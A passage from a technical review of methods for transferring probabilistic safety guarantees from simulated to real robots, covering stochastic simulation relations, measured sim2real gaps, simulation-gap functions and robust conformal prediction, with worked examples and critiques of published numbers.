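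An older method gives a much weaker result for the second network. Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Compositional Construction of Infinite Abstractions for Networks of Stochastic Control Systems*, use a "simulation function", a number that measures the distance between the two states and whose expected growth they can bound. An inequality then converts the bound on the expectation into a bound on the probability of a large gap. The method scales well, and the 2018 paper reduces a network with 222 dimensions to 3. For the second network, though, it bounds the probability that the first simplification causes too large a gap at 0.8794. The grid adds 0.0117, which leaves a guarantee of 10.89%. (The 2019 paper prints this as 0.1089%, having mistaken a fraction for a percentage.)

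The treatment of noise is a more likely cause of the improvement than making both simplifications at once, which is the 2019 paper's explanation. The first simplification alone accounts for nearly all of the older method's loss. The 2018 construction gives the two models independent noise, which drives them apart even if they are otherwise alike, whereas the 2019 examples let the simple model use the same noise as the detailed one.

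### Subtracting δ inside the recursion

The correction 1 − (1 − δ)^(T+1) grows with every step up to the horizon, even after the task has ended. For a task without a deadline, it eventually becomes so large that it leaves no guarantee. Haesaert and Soudjani avoid this for syntactically co-safe linear temporal logic, a language for properties that a run can fulfil in finitely many steps, such as "avoid the zone until you reach the goal". A small automaton tracks how much of the task the run has completed and enters an accepting state when the task is done.

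Let V_k(x, q) be a lower bound on the probability of finishing within k steps, from state x of the simple model and automaton state q. Starting from V₀ = 0, the recursion for a fixed policy is

V_{k+1}(x, q) = max{0, E[V_k(x′, q′)] − δ},

where x′ and q′ are the next states and V_k counts as 1 if q′ is accepting. The subtraction covers the worst case at that step, in which the pairing breaks with probability δ and every broken run fails. Runs that have finished keep their value of 1 and lose nothing further. To include ε, the recursion considers every output within ε of the simple model's output and uses the automaton state with the lowest value. This does the same work as tightening the formula, one step at a time.

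The total loss is at most δ times the average number of steps to completion. Spork and colleagues obtained a bound of the same form. The step count also stops if a run enters a state from which it never finishes.

For example, a simple model might finish with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stay where it is. With δ = 0.001, the recursion settles at V = 0.1 + 0.9V − 0.001, so V = 0.99. The loss of 0.01 is δ times the average completion time of ten steps. If the correction is applied at the end instead, the engineer has to choose a horizon N. The bound is then 0.999^N − 0.9^N, which peaks at about 0.947 for 45 steps and falls to 0.819 at 200 steps and 0.37 at 1,000.

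The gain depends on when the task ends. The toy robot must stay clear of the zone for all 200 steps, including those after it reaches the goal, so no run can finish early. The recursion would then subtract 0.001 at each of the 200 steps, for a total loss of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.181 lost by applying the correction at the end.

One of Haesaert and Soudjani's case studies is a delivery robot on a square floor 20 units wide. At each step it moves by up to one unit in each coordinate, plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. It must pick up a package and bring it to a collection point without hitting an obstacle. The simple model rounds positions to a grid, with a rounding error of at most 0.416 in one coordinate and 0.433 in the other. The interface function adds the difference between the simple and the real position to the planned command, which cancels the previous rounding error. Only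 the newest error remains, and its length is at most √(0.416² + 0.433²) = 0.6, the published ε. Because the same noise moves both models, δ is zero. In simulation the robot completed the task in all three runs from each of two starting positions. The guaranteed probability is lower for starts in the passage on the right, where the robot has to take a narrower route.

The other case study, in which one car follows another, shows how a cruder model weakens the guarantee. Haesaert and Soudjani reduce three state variables to one and obtain ε = 1.2266 and δ = 0.03. The car's output must enter the interval from −2 to 2 and stay there for a short time. Tightening the interval by ε on each side means the simple model has to reach the interval from −0.77 to 0.77, which is less than two fifths as wide. The guaranteed probability of satisfaction can also fall by three percentage points for each step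 of the average completion time.

### What the real system has to supply

In all these examples, the detailed system is itself a set of equations. To calculate δ, the engineer needs the probabilities of that system's next states for every pair in the relation and every command. A simulator provides these for the simulated robot, but the theory doesn't provide them for the real one. If the detailed model omits an event, δ doesn't account for it. For example, an engineer who didn't know that a shiny panel in the F1/10 corridor broke the pairing on every pass would have calculated a small δ there, when it should have been near 1.

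The refined controller also has to observe the real system's full state to update its internal copy. The racing car had only its LiDAR and no direct measurement of its position.

Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Design Control of Parametric Stochastic Systems*, acknowledge that guarantees of this kind hold only for the specific model. They replace the single detailed model with a family of models, one for each value of an unknown parameter θ. They assume the true value lies in a known set and look for one controller that meets the bound for every model in the family. This is difficult because θ is unknown, so the controller's internal copy must not depend on it.

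Their linear example has two coordinates. At each step the state shrinks to 0.9 times its value, the command pushes it, Gaussian noise disturbs it, and an unknown constant θ shifts it. They pair each state only with itself and let the noise hide the shift, since a shift of 0.1 looks like noise that happened to be 0.1 larger. The internal copy then simply takes over the real state, and the refined controller is the original one. For noise with variance 1 in each coordinate, the probability that the noise cannot hide the shift is

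δ = 1 − 2Φ(−‖θ‖/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖θ‖ is the largest possible length of the shift. This is the total variation distance between two bell curves whose centres are ‖θ‖ apart.

With each component of θ between −0.09 and 0.09, the largest length of θ is 0.127 and δ is 0.051, the published value. But the example specifies a noise variance of 0.5, and the same formula, rescaled for that variance, gives 0.072. The recursion subtracts δ at every step, so the guarantee can fall to zero when the average completion time is 20 steps with δ = 0.051, or 14 steps with δ = 0.072. Rounding to a grid adds ε = 0.95, which reduces the target region's height from 4 to 2.1.

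This method works better for noisy systems. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the same shift would give δ = 0.475. For a precise machine with a small constant error, it is therefore better to put the error into ε, as with the toy robot's extra millimetre per step.

In a second example, the Van der Pol oscillator, Schön and colleagues let δ vary with the state. The oscillator's parameter lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and the simple model uses 1. With the noise they specify, the formula gives a δ of about 0.03 at the point (0, 1) and 0.58 at (3, 3), a corner of the region in which the oscillator must stay. A single constant for the whole region would have to be at least 0.58, whereas a δ that varies with the state applies the larger values only to runs that go near the corner. It could also confine the effect of a shiny panel to one stretch of corridor if the panel's position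 were known.

Some mismatches, such as a load that a customer may place anywhere on the robot, have no sensible probability distribution. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) extends the relation to such disturbances, provided the engineer knows a set that contains them. The method averages over the random noise and assumes the worst case within the set. The paper tests it on a simulated vehicle with four state variables.

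### Relations learned from data

Data can replace some of this knowledge. *Bayesian Formal Synthesis of Unknown Systems via Robust Simulation Relations* (Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayesian regression to compute a credible set, a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability given the data, and then designs a controller that is robust over the whole region. Nobody has to know the parameter set in advance, but the method still relies on assumptions about the form of the equations and the prior distribution. If the equations have no term for a reflected laser ray, more data will narrow the credible set around the wrong model.

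Other methods don't assume a parametric form. The survey by Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, listed formal analysis from data as an open problem. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports several methods that build a finite MDP from sampled transitions and bound its distance from the unknown system. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), the learned model contains ambiguity sets, which are sets of distributions meant to include the true one. If these sets meet a certain condition, a simulation relation holds and the lower bound also holds for the refined controller. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives an error bound for properties with a deadline. The bound grows in proportion to the horizon and shrinks as the data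 accumulate.

A finite set of samples cannot include every point of a continuous space, so some of these methods need a Lipschitz condition, a known limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states. A limit set for the F1/10 car from the geometry of the walls would not have allowed for the sudden jumps that reflections cause in the LiDAR readings. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) states that methods for learning simulation relations also typically require measurements of the full state.

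The source of the samples matters as much as their number. *DARSY* (2026), a software tool for building such models and designing policies on them, is meant for systems accessible only through a simulator or experimental data. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) likewise offers guarantees when only a black-box simulation model is available. If the transitions are simulated, the confidence level covers the difference between the learned model and the simulator, but the difference between the simulator and the hardware is unchanged. A simulation-gap function addresses that second difference directly by bounding the measured distance between a robot and its simulator after one step.

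It is hard to collect as many real transitions as these bounds require. Suppose an engineer could see from each transition whether the pairing had broken. To show with 95% confidence that δ is at most 0.001 for a single state and command, she would need about 3,000 transitions without a break, and as many again for every other region of states. The toy robot makes 3,000 transitions in fifteen runs, and fifteen successful runs already support an equally high bound without any relation. For one policy and one task, direct testing therefore takes fewer real transitions. A learned relation can take fewer overall when the engineer reuses the same transitions to design and certify controllers for many tasks.

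## A walking robot whose distance from its simulator was measured

An engineer has to know how much a model differs from the real robot to carry a guarantee from one to the other. Three researchers at the California Institute of Technology measured this difference in two ways in 2022. They first compared how well a walking robot and its simulator met the same requirement. Later they compared a robot's position and heading with what a simple model predicted a fraction of a second ahead, then added errors of the measured size to the model and tested controllers in it.

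### Comparing robustness values

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, used the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. The requirement is about its speed after a command to walk at velocity v. In the first half second the robot must not overshoot v by more than a margin δ_o, and for the next second it must stay within δ_s of v. The robustness value is

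ρ = min{ min over t ≤ 0.5 of (v + δ_o − speed(t)), min over 0.5 ≤ t ≤ 1.5 of (δ_s − |v − speed(t)|) }.

Commands range from −0.2 to 0.3, where a negative value means walking backwards and overshoot counts in the other direction. For any command, the real robot's expected robustness is at least the simulator's minus the expected difference between them. Taking the worst command for each term gives

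min over v of E[ρ_real] ≥ min over v of E[ρ_sim] − max over v of E|ρ_real − ρ_sim|.

The last term is the gap. To estimate it with few hardware runs, Akella and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, which fits a curve to the results so far and then tries the command where the gap could still be largest. Their stated confidence is very high, but to get it they had to assume a limit on how irregular the true curve can be.

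In the simulator, the robustness value for the worst command was 0.014. The gap between the simulator and the real robot was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on an outdoor ramp of about four degrees, and the gaps on grass and sand fell between these values. The laboratory bound is 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091. A negative lower bound means only that success is not guaranteed, although Akella and colleagues took the negative bounds to mean that the robot would fail. The same measurements allow a real value as high as about 0.14. The robot did fail in the worst laboratory run, with a value of −0.0454, when told to walk forwards at full speed. This was probably because its battery was losing charge, which the command alone does not determine.

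A positive bound would also have given little information about the satisfaction probability, because it applies to the average score. A robot that scores 0.1 in nine runs and −0.5 in the tenth averages 0.04 but fails 10% of the time.

### Comparing states after one step

The second paper, *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), covers a quadruped and the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. It models both as a "unicycle", which has a position and a heading, drives at a commanded speed and turns at a commanded rate.

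Comparing the quadruped with its unicycle model requires two maps, because the model has no legs. The first, M_x, turns the real state into a model state by keeping only position and heading. The second, M_u, turns a model command into inputs for the real robot. For the quadruped, M_u is the existing walking controller, which runs 1,000 times a second. The wheeled robots accept the model's commands directly.

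Let x₀ be a real starting state and û a command. Write f̂ for the model's prediction of the next state, and O(x₀, û) for the position and heading of the real robot after the same time. The error is

‖O(x₀, û) − f̂(M_x(x₀), û)‖.

One model step lasts 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robots and 0.1 seconds for the quadruped. The sim2real gap is an upper bound on the error over one step, for any state and command. No finite set of experiments can establish such a bound, so Akella and colleagues looked for a number that the error rarely exceeds.

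They sent the robot to a random position and recorded its state once it was within 10 centimetres of that position. They then gave it a random speed and turn rate and measured the error after one step. The robot followed the command for one to two seconds in all, which scattered its position before the next measurement and made the samples roughly independent. This procedure defines a "comparison distribution" over pairs of states and commands.

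The largest of N independent errors then serves as the measured gap. If a new error exceeds some level q with probability ε, the largest of the N errors is below q only when all of them are, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. The largest error therefore covers a new one with probability at least 1 − ε, at confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For 90 samples and ε = 0.05, the chance of falling short is 0.95^90 ≈ 0.01, so the largest error gives 95% coverage at 99% confidence. This holds for any distribution of errors, and the same arithmetic applies to a set of simulated runs without a failure.

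For the wheeled robots, the largest of 600 errors was 0.198. Akella and colleagues had collected 2,400 errors in total, and 0.198 was above the 99.5th percentile of the full set.

They next widened the model by adding a random disturbance at every step, drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius is the measured gap. They ran controllers in this model on random obstacle courses of up to 200 steps. A controller passed if 300 runs supported a success probability of at least 99% at 95% confidence. They tried at least ten sets of controllers, which would normally call for a correction for multiple testing, but 20,000 further simulated runs confirmed the bound. They then drove the real robots.

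| | Wheeled robots | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Error samples | 600 | 100 |
| Coverage of a new error, at 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Course | 8 × 5 grid, 10 fixed and 3 moving obstacles | 5 × 5 grid, 5 fixed obstacles |
| Successful hardware runs | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Lower bound from these runs alone, at 95% confidence | 0.928 | 0.741 |

The hardware results are consistent with the 99% from the widened model, but they are too few to confirm it.

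### From one step to two hundred

Akella (2023) makes explicit in his doctoral thesis, *Reliable Controller Synthesis*, that the coverage guarantee applies to a single step. If the error has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap at each step, these chances can add up to 100% over 200 steps. The theorem therefore allows every run to leave the widened model at some point. Keeping the total at 1% would mean allowing only 0.005% per step, which takes about 60,000 samples instead of 600.

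Even then, the states and commands during a run would have to follow the comparison distribution. The probability 1 − ε applies to a new pair drawn from that distribution, but a policy chooses its own commands and so influences which states it reaches. For example, commands in the top 5% of both the speed range and the turn-rate range make up 0.25% of the random commands. Since the theorem allows exceptions for 0.5% of pairs, the error could exceed 0.198 for every one of these commands. There is also a 22% chance that 600 samples include no such command. A policy trained to reach its goal quickly might use these commands at half of its steps, and the error could exceed the gap at all of those steps without contradicting the theorem. The A1's worst laboratory run also came at the edge of the command range.

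An engineer could avoid both problems by running the policy on the hardware and recording the largest error in each run. With 99% confidence, the largest error across ninety runs would bound the error throughout a new run with probability at least 95%. But if all ninety runs succeeded, they would also show, with the same confidence, that the policy succeeds with probability at least 95%. As with a learned simulation relation, the error measurements are useful only if the engineer reuses them for other controllers, which may visit different states.

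Another problem is that the widened model represents the gap as disturbances in random directions, which largely cancel out, while a real error may always point the same way. The toy robot's extra millimetre per step adds up to 20 centimetres over 200 steps, whereas random disturbances of up to a millimetre would typically move it about 7 millimetres in each coordinate. A controller that corrects the robot's position reduces both figures, but its success rate under random disturbances is still weak evidence of its success rate under a constant error.

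In another respect, the widened model is too conservative, because the 0.198 combines metres and radians. A wheeled robot drives less than 7 millimetres in one step of a thirtieth of a second, so most of the error was probably in its heading, where 0.198 radians is about 11 degrees. The widened model can still shift the robot sideways by almost 20 centimetres in one step. A separate bound for each coordinate would avoid such unrealistic shifts.

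### Gaps that depend on the state and the command

Like a single δ for a whole region, a single gap has to cover the places where the model is worst. In his thesis, Akella let the bound vary with the position of a drone flying in wind. He took the largest error in each group of 60 consecutive measurements, added a margin for differences between nearby positions, and fitted a surface through the results. With less than a minute of flight data, a controller using this surface completed its path at least twice as fast as before in all four test conditions. The guarantee for the surface is weaker than these results suggest, because the theorem requires all groups to be reliable at once. Each group is reliable with probability 1 − 0.95^60 = 95.4%, but a full minute at 50 measurements per second makes 50 groups, and the probability that all of them are reliable is 0.954^50, or about 9%.

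Simulation-gap functions bound each coordinate separately and can depend on both the state and the command. So far, researchers have used them to measure the distance between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator that stands in for the real robot. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, used a neural network as the function and treated the simulator as deterministic. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, allowed for a simulator with random noise w. For each coordinate i they look for a function γ_i such that

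|E[f̂_i(x, u, w)] − f_i(x, u)| ≤ γ_i(x, u),

where f is now the mathematical model and f̂ the simulator. The estimate takes three steps:

1. They choose a grid so that every state is within a distance r of a grid state. From each grid state, and for each command in a finite set, they simulate one step many times and average the results.
2. They fit a function, such as a weighted sum of the state and command variables, that is at least as large as every measured difference plus a tolerance δ₁. Among such functions they choose the one with the smallest maximum.
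3. They add L·r for the states between grid points, and a second tolerance δ₂.

L is a Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast the compared quantities can change with the state. If L is 2 and the nearest grid state is 0.01 away, the difference can be at most 0.02 larger than at that grid state. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate L from data, so their estimate can be too low if the data don't cover a region where the quantities change quickly. The correction can also make up most of the result. For a simulated robot with wheels that let it drive sideways, Sangeerth and Jagtap set the network's Lipschitz constant to 10. With their grid spacing, this adds about 0.17, while the network's largest output was 0.11.

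The tolerances cover the difference between an average of n simulated steps and the true expected value. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this difference exceeds δ is at most σ²/(nδ²), where σ² is the variance of a single result. This bound works for any distribution with a known limit on the variance.

### The TurtleBot experiment

Sangeerth and colleagues tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. They simulated each step 1,000 times and bounded the variance of the x-coordinate by 0.007. The published tolerance of 0.01 is probably a misprint for 0.05, which reproduces both the published failure probability of 0.0028 and the published gap of about 0.112. A tolerance of 0.01 would raise the failure probability to 0.07 and lower the overall guarantee from 95.95% to about 57%. With 0.05, the gap is the sum of 0.01 from the fitted function,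 0.002 from the Lipschitz correction and 0.1 from the two tolerances of 0.05, so almost 90% of it is an allowance for sampling error.

A more serious problem is that Chebyshev's inequality bounds the failure probability for one pair of grid state and command, but the fitted function has to be right for all pairs at once. At 0.0028 per pair, the bounds add up to more than 1 after 358 pairs, and the grid has far more. The data may still be sufficient, because if the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with the same variance bound, the failure probability for each pair is below 10⁻⁷⁰, which is negligible even for billions of pairs. Sangeerth and colleagues mention this kind of analysis as future work.

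To design a controller, they treat the next state as lying anywhere in the band

f(x, u) ± γ(x, u).

A software tool divides the state space into cells and finds, for each cell and command, every cell the band can reach. It keeps a command only if the robot can still reach the target from all of these cells without hitting an obstacle. This method also covers an error that always points the same way, which the random disturbances in the earlier widened model did not.

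However, the published numbers do not fit this design. The TurtleBot can move at most 0.01 metres in one step of 0.01 seconds, while the band allows an error of 0.112, so no controller could keep the robot away from an obstacle if the error always pushed it that way. In a second experiment, the motor of a pendulum can change the angular velocity by 0.015 per step, while the band allows an error of about 0.12. The step length or the gap used in the design must therefore have differed from the published values, so it is unclear what the stated guarantees of 95.95% and 93.8% apply to.

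The guarantees also concern only the average trajectory, which can avoid an obstacle even if some individual runs hit it. A bound on the average next state does not automatically extend to the average path, because the TurtleBot's movement depends on the cosine of its heading, and the cosine of the average heading generally differs from the average of the cosines.

The simulated runs are better evidence. An earlier controller, based on a gap function that ignored noise, collided in 44 of 1,000 Gazebo runs from one starting state. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same state. As with the toy robot's 1,000 clean runs, this gives a lower bound of 0.997 on the new controller's probability of success. The bound applies to individual runs, but only in Gazebo and from that starting state.

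Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work. Their sampling plan would be impossible on hardware because, at the published spacing, the grid needs at least 4.8 million states, with 441 commands at each state and 1,000 repetitions of each command. That is more than two trillion steps, which is hard to reconcile even with the reported 8.7 hours of simulation. A version for real robots would need far fewer samples, so it would have to use either a coarser grid with a larger Lipschitz correction or random sampling, which would leave some states and commands uncovered.

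## A robot arm monitored under a bounded distribution shift

If an engineer knows only how far a robot can stray from its simulator in one step, the errors can add up over 200 steps until no guarantee is left. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, instead treat a whole run as a single random draw. They built a monitor for a Franka robot arm that observes the first part of a run, predicts the rest, and gives a lower bound on the run's final robustness value. The bound has to hold for every deployment distribution within a chosen distance of the simulator's. The formula doesn't include the number of steps, but someone has to supply the distance.

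### Bounding the next error

The monitor's predictions are wrong by varying amounts. Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one, for any predictor and any distribution of errors. The engineer runs the simulator K more times and records one error for each run. These calibration runs are not used to train the predictor.

If the next run comes from the same distribution, its error and the K recorded errors are K + 1 independent draws. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is no larger than the p-th smallest recorded error with probability at least p/(K + 1). To reach a probability of 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability, the engineer uses

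p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.

With 1,500 calibration runs and δ = 0.2, the cutoff is the 1,201st smallest error. The cutoff's coverage is the probability that a new error stays within it. Geng and colleagues used the same formula to bound the racing car's perception errors.

The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new runs, so the cutoff from any one set may give slightly more or less coverage. With 1,500 calibration runs, the standard deviation of the coverage is about one percentage point.

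### Moving the cutoff to allow for a shift

If the deployed robot behaves differently from the simulated one, its errors may rank high more often than the formula assumes. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, deal with this by choosing a larger cutoff. They measure the difference between the sampled distribution D₀ and the deployment distribution D by an f-divergence,

D_f(D, D₀) = E[f(r)],

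where r is the ratio of D's probability density to D₀'s and the average is over draws from D₀. The function f is convex and has f(1) = 0, so two identical distributions have divergence zero. Setting f(r) = ½|r − 1| gives the total variation distance, and f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The ambiguity set contains every D whose divergence from D₀ is at most ε. (In the section on simulation relations, ε was a distance between outputs and δ the probability that a pairing breaks. Here ε is the permitted shift.)

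Suppose a cutoff has coverage β in the simulator. Its coverage z in deployment can be lower, but not by so much that the two probabilities alone would imply a divergence above ε. The lowest possible value is

g(β) = the smallest z in [0, 1] for which β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε.

Under total variation distance, the left-hand side of the inequality equals |z − β|, so g(β) = max(0, β − ε). The inverse g⁻¹(τ) is the largest β for which g(β) is at most τ. Here it equals τ + ε, capped at 1. To guarantee coverage of 1 − δ in deployment, the engineer needs a cutoff with coverage g⁻¹(1 − δ) in the simulator.

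Cauchois and colleagues add a correction for the finite number of runs. They define

δₙ = 1 − g((1 + 1/K) g⁻¹(1 − δ))

and take the quantile of the recorded errors at level g⁻¹(1 − δₙ). In total variation, g and g⁻¹ cancel and the level is (1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε), so the engineer uses the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉-th smallest error.

The bound ε is on the distance between trajectory distributions, but the cutoff applies to errors, which are computed from the trajectories. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to two random quantities never increases the f-divergence between their distributions, so if the trajectory distributions are within ε of each other, the error distributions are too. For total variation, this is because any event about the error, such as "the error exceeds 0.1", is also an event about the trajectory.

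For 1,500 calibration runs and δ = 0.2, the cutoff moves as follows.

| Shift ε | Coverage needed in the simulator | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 1,201st smallest error |
| 0.051 | 0.851 | 1,278th |
| 0.0975 | 0.8975 | 1,348th |
| 0.15 | 0.950 | 1,426th |
| 0.199 | 0.999 | 1,500th (the largest) |
| 0.2 or more | 1 | none |

### Why the shift must stay below δ

At ε = 0.2 the bound becomes infinite. A deployment distribution at that distance can match the simulator in 80% of runs and produce arbitrarily large errors in the other 20%, and simulated runs alone cannot exclude this. More calibration runs help only below the threshold, where the smallest sufficient number is

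K ≥ (1 − δ + ε)/(δ − ε).

For δ = 0.2, this comes to 6 runs at a shift of 0.051 and 999 at 0.199. A safety engineer who wants δ = 0.01 must know that the shift is below 0.01.

The same limit caps the toy robot's guarantee at 0.819, since its simulated and real trajectories can be 0.181 apart. If we treat the negative of each run's robustness value as its "error", the formula gives a certificate that needs no monitor. With 1,000 clean runs, it guarantees 1000/1001 − 0.181 = 0.818, almost the same as the 0.816 from coupling and the Clopper-Pearson bound. The horizon still matters if the engineer has to derive ε from the per-step mismatch.

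### Carrying a box past an inspector

The Franka arm picks up a cube with sides of 3 centimetres, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down at a target. Near the inspector the box must move slowly. Write d_goal and d_person for the box's distances, in metres, from the target and the inspector. The requirement is

φ = F(d_goal ≤ 0.2) ∧ F(d_person ≤ 0.9) ∧ G(d_person < 0.9 → speed ≤ 0.6),

where the arrow means "implies" and each operator covers the whole run of 917 steps. The box starts at least a metre from the inspector and its target is 1.1 metres away from him, so the arm has to bring it closer on the way.

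In the sampled distribution, the box starts at a random point in a 20-centimetre square. In the "deployment" distribution, the square is shifted 1 centimetre along each axis. Both sets of runs come from NVIDIA's Isaac simulator, not a physical arm.

At step 400, a recurrent neural network predicts the remaining 516 steps. The direct monitor computes the robustness value ρ̂ of the observed and predicted steps together. For each calibration run, the error is ρ̂ − ρ, where ρ is the true value, so only overestimates give positive errors. During a new run, the monitor subtracts the cutoff from ρ̂ to get a lower bound on ρ. For example, if ρ̂ is 0.15 and the cutoff is 0.1, the bound is 0.05, which is positive, so the run should satisfy φ.

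Zhao and colleagues interpret a positive bound as a guarantee that the run satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − δ. This is too strong for an individual warning system, because the theorem limits how often the bound is wrong over all runs, including those where it is negative and nobody relies on it. If the bound is positive in half of the runs, the theorem allows up to 40% of those runs to violate φ. Zhao and colleagues also describe a version that scales the cutoff according to the first part of the run, which can make the bounds more informative but has the same limitation.

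### Coverage with and without the correction

Zhao and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated F-16 aircraft that must stay at or above 60 feet. They took one trajectory from a simulator and added independent noise to the height at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the sampled distribution and 3.5 feet in deployment. The monitor predicted the last 5 steps. With 2,000 calibration runs and δ = 0.2, allowing for the estimated shift of 0.142 raises the cutoff from the 1,601st to the 1,885th smallest error. Over 50 repetitions with 100 test runs each, only the robust version of the direct monitor reached the intended 80% coverage.

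For the arm, they used 1,500 calibration runs and 200 test runs in each of 50 repetitions, with an estimated shift of 0.051. They show coverage as histograms, without averages, and conclude that the ordinary cutoff cannot handle the shift. If 0.051 is right, the ordinary cutoff's true coverage is at least about 75%, so the shift can lower coverage by at most about five percentage points. The repetitions also share much of their data, because each draws its calibration runs from the same 1,734.

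The published coverage excludes failed grasps. Zhao and colleagues kept only runs in which the box ended less than 30 centimetres from its target. On a real arm, a monitor at step 400 cannot determine whether the run will meet this condition. A shift that made the gripper drop more boxes would not have affected the results.

### Finding out which part of the requirement is at risk

The direct monitor gives one bound for the whole formula, so a low value might mean that the box will miss its target or that it will pass the inspector too fast. Two other monitors, which Zhao and colleagues call interpretable, give a separate bound for each comparison in the formula at each future step.

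Variant I works with predicted states. For each calibration run, it divides the prediction error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs, and records the largest of these ratios. A single cutoff for the ratios defines a ball around each predicted state. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true future state lies inside its ball. The monitor finds the worst value of each comparison within each ball and combines these values using the formula's "and", "always" and "eventually".

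Variant II bounds the error of each comparison directly, without the balls. For example, it records how far the predicted distance to the inspector falls on the wrong side of the true distance. This bound is usually less pessimistic, because a position error matters only if it affects the comparison.

Both variants use one maximum per run, which allows a much larger shift. An earlier monitor by some of the same researchers divided δ among the H future steps, so with the robust correction the shift would have to be less than δ/H, or about 0.0004 for 516 steps and δ = 0.2.

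On the arm, Variant I was too slow to run on the full trajectories, so Zhao and colleagues kept only 25 of the 917 steps. The requirement to "always" move slowly near the inspector is therefore checked at only about one step in 37, and a brief burst of speed between those steps goes undetected. With an estimated shift of 0.076, the bounds from both variants held in more than 80% of test runs. In the F-16 example, they did so even without the correction for shift, because combining so many worst cases had already made the bounds low enough.

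### Where the 0.051 came from

To estimate the shift for the arm, Zhao and colleagues took 800 runs from each distribution and computed the monitor's errors. They smoothed each set of errors into a density curve and integrated the difference between the two curves. The true shift could be larger than this estimate, since smoothing can hide real differences. Chance differences between the samples can also inflate the estimate. If the errors were normally distributed and smoothed with a common default setting, two samples of 800 from the same distribution would differ by about 0.04 on average. An estimate of 0.051 is therefore hard to tell from no shift.

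The estimate requires runs from the deployment distribution, which is a more basic difficulty. An engineer who has 800 such runs can apply ordinary conformal prediction to them, using the 641st smallest error as the bound, and needs neither ε nor the simulator's calibration runs. Even four such runs would give a finite bound at δ = 0.2, since the largest of four errors is at least as large as a fifth run's error with probability 80%, though this bound would vary widely between sets of four.

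Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift to validate their algorithms, but they say that in practice ε can serve as a tuning parameter, as is common in robust control. The guarantee is then conditional on the shift being at most the chosen value. Cauchois and colleagues, by contrast, call estimating the expected future shift an essential part of their method. The racing-car monitor of Lin and colleagues needs no ε, but its guarantee covers only a long-run average.

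### Computing the shift from the starting positions

We can calculate a bound on the arm's distribution shift without any test runs. The two starting squares have 20-centimetre sides and overlap in a square with 19-centimetre sides. The overlap is 0.95² = 0.9025 of either square, so the total variation distance between the starting distributions is 0.0975. If nothing else changes, a given starting position leads to the same distribution of trajectories in both cases, so the trajectory distributions are also 0.0975 apart, although discarding failed grasps can alter this slightly. The engineer would then use the 1,348th smallest error instead of the 1,278th.

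The shift in the errors may well be smaller, as the estimates of 0.051 and 0.076 suggest. A box that starts half a centimetre outside the old square follows a trajectory that was impossible in the sampled distribution, but the monitor's error on that trajectory may be 0.03, which also occurs in many runs from the old square. The data processing inequality allows such a reduction but does not determine its size.

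In the F-16 example, the noise distributions at a single step are only 0.074 apart, but the noise at all 106 steps is usually enough to tell whether its standard deviation is 3 or 3.5 feet. By our calculation, the trajectory distributions are about 0.74 apart, and with that value for ε, no guarantee above 26% is possible. The monitor can use a smaller shift, 0.142, because that number describes its errors rather than whole trajectories. Zhao and colleagues obtained it by comparing 1,000 runs from each distribution.

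An engineer who relies on the starting positions alone has little margin at δ = 0.2. If the square moved by 2.2 centimetres in both directions instead of 1 centimetre, the distance between the trajectory distributions would be about 0.208 and the bound would be infinite.

The moved square also conflicts with the general definition of f-divergence that Zhao and colleagues use. That definition requires D to be absolutely continuous with respect to D₀, so any event with probability zero in the simulator must also have probability zero in deployment. Here 9.75% of deployment runs start outside the old square, where the density ratio is undefined. Total variation is still defined as the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any event, so the cutoffs remain valid.

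The KL divergence, however, is infinite in this case. This is a drawback because a finite KL divergence never makes the bound infinite. For example, with δ = 0.2 and a KL divergence of 0.5, the formula for g requires coverage of about 99.3% in the simulator, which takes roughly 145 calibration runs. The KL divergence avoids the threshold by excluding from the start any event the simulator never produces, such as a laser reflection missing from the racing car's model.

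### A swarm flying slightly slower

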